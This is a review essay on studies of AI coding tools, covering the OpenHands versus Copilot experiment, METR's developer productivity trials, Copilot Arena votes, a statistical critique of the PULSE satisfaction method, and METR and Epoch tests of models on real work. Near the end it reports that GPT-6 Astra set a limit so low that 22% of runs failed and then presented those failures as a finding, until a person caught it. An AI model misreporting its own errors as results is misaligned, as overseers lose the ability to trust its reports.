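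The 20 participants were students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used an agent. They had 40 minutes each with Copilot and OpenHands, in random order, on the same type of task. The three types were collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing software project, and fixing a bug in one. The team adapted the tasks from two benchmarks for agents, GAIA and SWE-Bench, and picked problems that OpenHands had failed to solve alone, so that a person could make a difference. OpenHands ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Copilot users could choose from several models of similar ability.

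| | GitHub Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User effort per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

Correct completion rose by 35 percentage points (p = 0.02). In a group of 20, that means 12 correct solutions instead of five. Much of the benefit came from OpenHands users leaving most of the setup, running and testing to the agent. Copilot users had to install the right version of Python and the project's packages, which took one of them about eight minutes, and they ran and tested all the code themselves.

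The halving of effort is harder to interpret because the researchers measured effort differently for the two tools. With Copilot, they counted the whole session. With OpenHands, they counted only the time between the agent's last action before a user's message and its first action after it. That time includes reading the output and writing the next instruction, but excludes the 15 minutes or so when the agent was working, even if the participant was watching it closely.

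OpenHands was slightly slower in total time. Its users benefited only if they could use the waiting time, which the study didn't test because everyone had a single task. One participant described "just kind of sitting there".

The effort figures also cover only correct solutions, roughly five with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands, and the mix of tasks differs between the two. Nobody solved either data-analysis task with Copilot, so only the OpenHands average could include those tasks. The completion figures don't have this limitation and are better evidence that the agent helped.

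Three of the four authors had ties to All Hands AI, the company that makes OpenHands. Robert Brennan listed it as his only affiliation, while Chen and Graham Neubig listed it alongside Carnegie Mellon. It is somewhat reassuring that the experiment used problems OpenHands couldn't solve alone and that the paper reports several unflattering survey results. A larger replication by an independent group would still be useful.

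In the survey, participants said OpenHands let them do things they couldn't do before (p = 0.0013) and took less mental effort (p = 0.0006). They were split on which tool was faster, better at keeping them in the flow, or more satisfying. Fifty-five percent said they understood Copilot's output better, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Participants tended to prefer continuing with Copilot (p = 0.04), even though they rated OpenHands as more competent than a human programmer.

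They knew Copilot well but had little experience with agents, which could explain part of that preference. Their inexperience probably also hurt their results with OpenHands, which makes the gain in correct solutions more impressive. But how a student uses an agent in the first 40 minutes is a poor predictor of how a professional would use one after six months.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

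Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 developers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. After a developer described a task, the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on it. The developers then reported how long they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

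Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

METR's result may contrast with Chen's because the two experiments compared different things. METR compared working with AI to working without it, while Chen's team compared an agent, OpenHands, with a copilot. An agent could beat a copilot and still slow down an expert who would have been fastest alone. The models don't explain the contrast, because METR's developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenHands also ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

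Familiarity with the code probably matters too. METR's developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, and Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains in unfamiliar code. Chen's students mostly worked in unfamiliar code. One added a feature to matplotlib, a large plotting library, without knowing how its code was organised.

The two groups also had to meet different standards. Chen's team checked whether the code met the task description, whereas METR's developers had to satisfy the reviewers of a mature project. Becker and colleagues mention early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right on some of these projects but left out tests and documentation. A strict reviewer might have asked for changes to some of the 12 correct solutions in Chen's study.

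The slowdown in METR's original study no longer applies to current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the original study took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear gain.

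METR considers even these figures unreliable, and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the cases where AI helps most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept others away. Some developers also had trouble reporting their time, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Chen's measure of effort has the same problem, and nobody seems to have a clean solution.

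Surveys avoid the refusals, but METR's first experiment is a good reason to distrust survey answers, because it found a gap between what programmers believed about AI's effect on their work and what was measured. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the gap in the first experiment.

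Researchers can also get around the refusals by giving everybody AI and varying the model. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Like Chen's team, METR counted the person's time and not the machine's. The pilot compared stronger and weaker models, as RealHumanEval did, but on a much longer task, and the stronger model clearly helped.

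The advantage may shrink in ordinary work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) summarises a study by Harvard's Yining Hua of a period in June 2026 when a US export order cut off access to Fable 5. Developers mostly used Opus 4.8 instead for about two and a half weeks, and projects accepted their work at nearly the same rate. The evidence is observational, and the two models may be close in ability.

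### Understanding what the agent changed

Faster coding doesn't lead to more finished work, possibly because somebody has to check the code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked at 718 companies as they adopted AI coding tools. (The first author is Fiona Chen, an economist at Harvard.) Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, involved more comments and led to revisions more often, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output.

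Some of Valerie Chen's participants had trouble following what the coding agent OpenHands did. Its work "seemed kind of hidden". One participant was surprised to get ten new files with more than a thousand lines each, and another asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file and, if so, why. Copilot users saw each piece of code as they added it, and one said that even its bad code helped them follow the changes.

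Participants in *Need Help?* showed little interest in explanations. Only one of the 69 suggestions they formally accepted explained existing code. But they were writing the program themselves, with an assistant at the side, whereas participants working with an agent had to judge code they had neither written nor watched anyone write. Chen and colleagues point out that most research on explanations has dealt with models' outputs, and that agents' actions need explaining too. Their study of agents didn't test any explanations, but participants were clear that they lacked a quick way to see what the agent had done and why the changes were necessary.

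## Evidence from coding tools in everyday use

In Chen's controlled experiments, programmers spent 20 to 40 minutes at a time on tasks that researchers had chosen. She has also helped build free tools that people use on their own projects, which record what users accept and how they rate it. These tools have far more users than the experiments did, but the researchers have no correct answers to check the work against, so they have to rely on users' choices and ratings.

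### Votes between two completions

*Copilot Arena* (2025), by equal first authors Chi and Chen and their colleagues, describes an extension for the code editor VS Code that suggests code as GitHub Copilot does, but shows two completions from different models, one above the other. The tab key accepts the top completion, shift and tab together accept the bottom one, and a programmer who wants neither keeps typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the code. The extension shuffles which model goes on top and shows nothing until both completions are ready, so position and speed shouldn't affect the vote.

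People are less likely to accept a suggestion if they have to wait, and the wait depends on the slower model in each pair. The team therefore used past data to estimate how long each pair would take and showed faster pairs more often, while still showing slow pairs sometimes so that every model got enough votes. This cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07.

Completions often have to fit between existing lines of code. Chat models did this badly, mostly because they got the format wrong or duplicated code that was already there. The team told the models to begin by repeating some of the code before the gap and to end by repeating some of the code after it, and then deleted the repeated code. On a benchmark of this task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama-3.1-70B from 7.4% to 49%.

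The team turned votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength chosen to best match the votes. A model with strength a beats one with strength b with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). For example, if A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the fitted strengths imply that A would beat C about 69% of the time, even if no user ever compared those two. The team also resampled the votes many times to estimate how much each strength could vary by chance.

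Over three months, the extension served 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest. The ranking had almost no relation to those of three static benchmarks, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. It was closer to the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chat answers, with correlations of 0.48 overall and 0.62 for coding questions.

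Chi and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of work people were doing. Their users wrote in 103 programming languages and 24 natural languages, while benchmarks tend to cover one of each and favour competition puzzles. Even on Chatbot Arena, only 40% of coding questions included any code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap in code. Users' preferences varied a lot between types of task, such as website work and algorithm design, but little between programming languages.

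This is plausible, but ten models are too few to establish it. A rank correlation among ten items must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero, so even the 0.62 falls short, and some of the comparisons covered fewer than ten models. The design may also have been a little unfair to small models, which did worse with users than on benchmarks. Small models are usually faster, and the extension hid that by holding back the faster completion until the slower one was ready.

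Votes show which completion looked better to users, who took a median of seven seconds to choose. The team got about one vote for every 390 suggestions. RealHumanEval had already given some reason to doubt that the suggestions people accept most are the ones that save them time.

Votes are also slow to collect for each new model. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *EDIT-Bench*, a test that anyone can rerun, from 2,672 AI edits that 458 users had accepted in their own code. Five programmers wrote tests for 109 of the users' requests, some as terse as "fix this", and translation expanded the set to 540 problems. Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the 40 models tested, solving 64.8% of the problems.

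### How PULSE estimates satisfaction

A coding agent may change many files before its user reacts, so researchers can't learn much about it from a user's choice between two snippets. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) used a method called PULSE to compare versions of the OpenHands agent. Chen led the study, and six of the ten authors were affiliated with OpenHands.

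In the first step, the chat window invites users to rate the agent from one to five stars each time the agent stops after carrying out an instruction. If a session includes several instructions, the researchers average the stars. The study covered 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, but users rated only 1,747 sessions (about 5%), with a mean of 4.07 stars.

The second step is to train a model on the rated sessions to predict the missing ratings, using 15 features of each session. A language model reads the user's messages and records the user's mood, the type of task, and seven kinds of trouble, such as a misunderstood request or unfinished work. The other features are the number of messages and whether the session included certain version-control actions, such as pushing code to a shared repository. The best predictor was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its predictions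 correlated with real ratings at 0.29, compared with 0.14 to 0.23 for large language models that read the whole session and predicted the rating.

The third step combines real and predicted ratings, using a technique called prediction-powered inference. For each version of the agent, the estimated average rating is

R + λ × (U − P)

where R is the average real rating, U is the average predicted rating for the unrated sessions, and P is the average predicted rating for the rated ones. The weight λ comes from the data and shrinks towards zero when the predictions are poor, which leaves the plain average of real ratings.

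In an invented example, users give agent A an average of 4.2 stars. The predictor's average is 4.1 for those same sessions and 3.9 for the unrated ones, which suggests that the rated sessions went unusually well. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.2 + 0.5 × (3.9 − 4.1) = 4.1. If the predictor rated every session 0.3 stars too high, both of its averages would rise by 0.3 and the estimate would not change. The researchers do the same for agent B and compare the two estimates.

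The table gives the change in satisfaction for each of four experiments, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change to the agent | Real ratings only | With PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
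| Changing when the agent condenses its history | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

Chen and colleagues report that PULSE made the intervals about 40% narrower on average, and that two of the four results became significant only because of it. They also conclude that the choice of model matters more than the software around it, but the table only weakly supports this, since the intervals overlap and the last row has a larger estimate than the first.

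### Problems with the narrower intervals

The 40% reduction in interval width is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.29. When unrated sessions far outnumber rated ones, this estimator's interval is at best √(1 − r²) times as wide as the ordinary one, where r is the correlation between predicted and real ratings. For r = 0.29, that factor is 0.957, so the interval would be about 4% narrower. The reductions in the four experiments were 61.5%, 26%, 65% and 5.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to how well the predictor fitted each experiment's sessions, but a reduction of more than 60% would require a correlation above 0.9.

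The paper also reports results for a simpler predictor, a logistic regression. Its correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.24, and it narrowed the intervals by 3% to 5.5%, roughly what the formula predicts. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the researchers applied the random forest to rated sessions it had already trained on. A forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its errors on those sessions would be much smaller than on new ones, and the intervals would be too narrow. The paper describes measuring the predictor's accuracy on held-out sessions, but doesn't mention using them for the intervals.

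If this is right, the benefits of showing the plan and of using Claude Sonnet 4 instead of its predecessor are unproven, because neither is significant with real ratings alone. The finding that users prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 doesn't depend on PULSE. The estimator is sound, and a better predictor could still make it worthwhile.

Another difficulty is that the method assumes rated and unrated sessions are alike. Rated sessions had noticeably more user messages but differed little on the other features. If people who leave ratings are happier than people who behave the same way but leave none, the formula can't detect it. A comparison between two agents can still be valid when such a bias affects both equally, but here the agent may have influenced who left a rating. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages in the rated GPT-5 sessions and 19.2 in the rated Claude sessions.

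Chen and colleagues take the lower number of messages as a sign that people gave up on GPT-5, but it could also mean that GPT-5 needed less correcting. In the planning experiment, they write that users sent more messages when they could see the plan, but their table shows fewer (13.2 against 19.2, p = 0.07). The users who could see the plan were also more satisfied, so the number of messages isn't a clear sign of whether users were satisfied. Code pushes are better evidence against GPT-5, since they occurred in 45% of its rated sessions and 61% of Claude's.

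User satisfaction doesn't show that code is correct. Ratings correlated at only about 0.1 with whether the session included a push or a commit, and a user can give five stars to code with a bug that surfaces a week later. The developers in METR's study couldn't even tell whether AI had made them faster. All the data also come from one platform, OpenHands, so the result for GPT-5 may partly reflect how well the platform worked with that model.

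### Where users and benchmarks disagreed

The study's comparison with static benchmarks is the part closest to Chen's original argument about explanations. Her team sorted the sessions into seven types of task, matched each type to a benchmark, and compared how much ratings and benchmark scores changed from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5. A positive number means GPT-5 did better.

| Type of task | Users' ratings | Benchmark |
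|---|---|---|
| Fixing continuous integration (automatic checks on new code) | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research on the web | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 led on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. Benchmark results and user preferences differed most on writing code from scratch, one of the agent's most common uses.

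The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that the two sets of results are anti-correlated. The paper reports a correlation of −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, but the published numbers give about +0.30. (For the earlier pair of Claude models, the same calculation gives 0.63, close to the reported 0.66.) With seven data points, none of these values differs significantly from zero. Some task types may also have had as few as 35 ratings, so differences of five or eight points could easily be noise. Still, a large lead on benchmarks didn't make GPT-5 more popular overall, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by its scores.

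### The case for studying people and agents together

In their position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang and colleagues use results like these to argue that researchers should optimise agents for working with people. They propose four dimensions to measure.

Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of a request matches what the user meant. An agent that starts coding on a wrong assumption can set off a "clarification spiral", the paper's term for a series of corrections that each lead to a new misunderstanding. Steerability is how well the agent shows its decisions while it works and changes course when the user steps in. Verification is how accurately a person can judge whether the result is right. Adaptability is how much the agent improves over repeated sessions, for example by remembering that a developer wants logging instead of print statements.

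The paper gives a formula for each. The formula for verification is the expected agreement between a person's verdict and the truth, which is close to what Chen's experiments on explanations measured. It also fits OpenHands users' complaint that they couldn't follow its changes, and the authors add that agents' fixes tend to be longer than the reference solutions even when they work. The other formulas are less convincing. One suggested way to compare the agent's understanding with the user's intention is word overlap, which would miss the difference made by a single "not". The formula for adaptability uses a generic measure of task performance, although the authors criticise earlier work for looking only at task success.

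They also answer three objections, including that human studies cost too much. They reply that researchers can use cheaper substitutes, such as simulated users, automatic measures of code complexity, and feedback from people already using a tool. PULSE is one of their examples, and SimEvals followed a similar idea for explanations. They admit that current simulated users are too cooperative and too much alike. PULSE may save much less than its paper reports. Feedback from deployed tools is the strongest part of the reply, because Copilot Arena got thousands of votes in exchange for free access to models.

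Another objection is that capability should come first and that companies can add a good interface later. Wang and colleagues don't oppose scaling up models, but they reply that training agents to work alone will produce agents that are good at working alone. They point to ChatGPT, which became useful to the public after OpenAI trained it on human preferences. The example also supports the objection, since OpenAI applied that training to a model that was already very capable.

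Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025; published in the Findings of ACL in 2026) suggest evaluating an agent as a collaborator by measuring how much more it and a person achieve together as the person puts in more effort. Most evaluations instead give an agent one attempt at a fully specified task. A good collaborator keeps adding value over many rounds and is usable enough that people don't quit early. Two agents with the same score on a first attempt could differ greatly on this measure.

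### Whether AI will take over coding

The most important objection is that AI will soon program by itself, which would make research on collaboration short-lived. Wang and colleagues reply that people's work would shift from writing code to specifying what they want and judging the results. Some decisions depend on taste or on facts that only one person or company knows, so people would still have to make them even if agents were more capable.

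Evidence from November 2026 strengthens the objection for writing code. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

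AI models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI found a similar split between benchmark results and performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks that people graded by hand. None met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

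A score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the job has been automated. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an October report on the previous versions of these models, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing, and somebody had to notice the error.

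For now, people are still needed for the specifying and judging that Wang and colleagues describe, but how long this will last is much less certain. The best average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, and Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. The part of the reply about taste and private knowledge is safer, because it doesn't depend on models making mistakes. But an agent that lacks a fact can ask for it, and answering a few questions is much less work than steering and checking an agent all day. Research on how people check work they didn't do will probably stay relevant longer than research on choosing between two completions, at least while somebody remains responsible for the result.
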